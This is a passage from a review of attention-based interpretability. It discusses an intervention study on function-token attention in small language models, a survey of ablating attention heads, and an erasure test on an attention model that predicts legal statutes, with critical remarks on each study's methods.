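This result agrees with the 2019 erasure tests, in which ranking hidden states by attention times gradient usually beat ranking them by attention alone. The agreement is useful because the BERT test masks words and reruns the whole model, whereas the erasure tests changed only the attention weights. But it doesn't show how well a BiLSTM's attention weights would do on the BERT test.

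### Moving attention in language models

If attention to certain tokens drives a language model's behaviour, giving those tokens more attention should change that behaviour. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this on GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA-3.2 models, all small by current standards. They started from the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks relay context along a sentence, so they added a constant to these tokens' attention scores before the softmax, in every head and layer.

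With the largest constant, 2, the average attention on the chosen tokens rose by 16% to 24%. The effects were disappointing:

- GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B showed no significant improvement.
- OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero.
- LLaMA-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but this result rests on only two runs.

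Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is "descriptive rather than prescriptive", and that these tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain. That fits their finding that inserting a comma at a clause boundary hurt predictions less than inserting a random word. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the probability of the target word fell by 0.007 with commas and by 0.029 with random words.

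The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The study checked that attention had moved at only one distance, five tokens, but many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90 tokens. It also reports the outcome as a change in "degradation", and the only percentage it defines under that name is the decline of attention with distance. It is therefore unclear to what extent, if any, the figures measure predictions.

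Dangal and Shakya's second argument conflicts with their own numbers. They tested whether models could recall an invented name from among four similar facts, and compared this with how quickly each model's average attention declines with distance. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT ranked the right name first in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-1B in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya describe this as the opposite of what the decline in attention would predict. But OPT's attention had fallen by 82% at that distance and LLaMA-1B's by 90%, so the model that kept more attention also recalled more. In both models, recall improved with distance while attention fell. This supports their view better, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

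For recurrent classifiers, the closest parallel is Jain and Wallace's shuffling test, which also imposed weights the model had not computed. Uniformly pushing attention towards commas and prepositions can't show whether a model's normal attention weights identify the words it used for its prediction.

The question matters in practice because methods such as H2O and SnapKV save memory by discarding stored information about tokens that have received little attention. Dangal and Shakya warn that this could discard information the model still needs, but they did not test it.

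### From single weights to whole heads

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* traces how much recent work has moved from reading attention weights to switching off heads. An experimenter sets a head's output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and measures how performance changes. According to the review, 70% to 90% of BERT's 144 heads can be removed with little loss. Some heads with readable patterns are dispensable, while some with obscure patterns are critical. Suppressing selected heads can also make a model produce less toxic text, which is better evidence that the heads matter than any attention map.

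The review is less reliable on the earlier dispute. It credits Serrano and Smith with correlations across the heads of BERT, which they did not test. Its list of limitations is more useful. Zeroing a head can put the model in a state it never reaches in normal use. One head may do several unrelated jobs. Backup heads can also take over for a zeroed head, making it look unimportant.

Switching off a head removes the values it carries as well as its weights, so it tests the head as a component and doesn't show which words mattered. The method would work well on Lin and colleagues' embedding. Unlike their summed map, replacing one row of $M$ with its average over many texts and rerunning the readout would show which of the 30 hops a prediction depended on.

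### A removal test on legal cases

Attention pooling is still in use, and some of its users now test their explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier that predicts which statutes apply to a court case from its description. A pretrained transformer turns each sentence of the description into a vector. For each statute, three attention heads compare the statute's text with the sentence vectors and compute weighted averages of those vectors. A readout then uses the averages to predict whether the statute applies. The explanation consists of the sentence that each head weights most heavily. For example, for a law against theft from a dwelling, the model selected a sentence about a complainant who found the room open and the machinery missing.

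To test the explanations, they first removed the highlighted sentences, up to three per prediction, and checked whether the model still predicted the statute. Then they gave the model only those sentences.

| Collection | Average sentences per case | Prediction lost without the highlighted sentences | Prediction kept with only those sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian courts, 100 statutes | 57 | 43.0% of 59,087 | 70.9% |
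| European Court of Human Rights, 10 articles | 72 | 12.2% of 1,657 | 90.2% |

Pawar and colleagues suggest that the European cases contain repeated information, so other sentences can make up for the missing ones. Serrano and Smith gave a similar explanation for their erasure results.

The transformer encodes each sentence separately, which avoids the main weakness of a BiLSTM, a recurrent encoder that mixes information between positions. A sentence's vector contains nothing from its neighbours, so a large weight refers to that sentence, and deleting the sentence has the same effect as erasing its weight. The favourable figures therefore can't be carried over to recurrent encoders.

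The test also lacks a control, because Pawar and colleagues do not report what happens when they remove three sentences at random. Losing 43% of predictions after removing at most three of some 57 sentences looks like a large effect, but it is hard to interpret without that comparison. The sufficiency figures need the same comparison, particularly for the European cases. If almost any three sentences about a prisoner's treatment would lead the model to predict the article on torture, the 90.2% would reflect the repetitiveness of the cases more than the attention weights.
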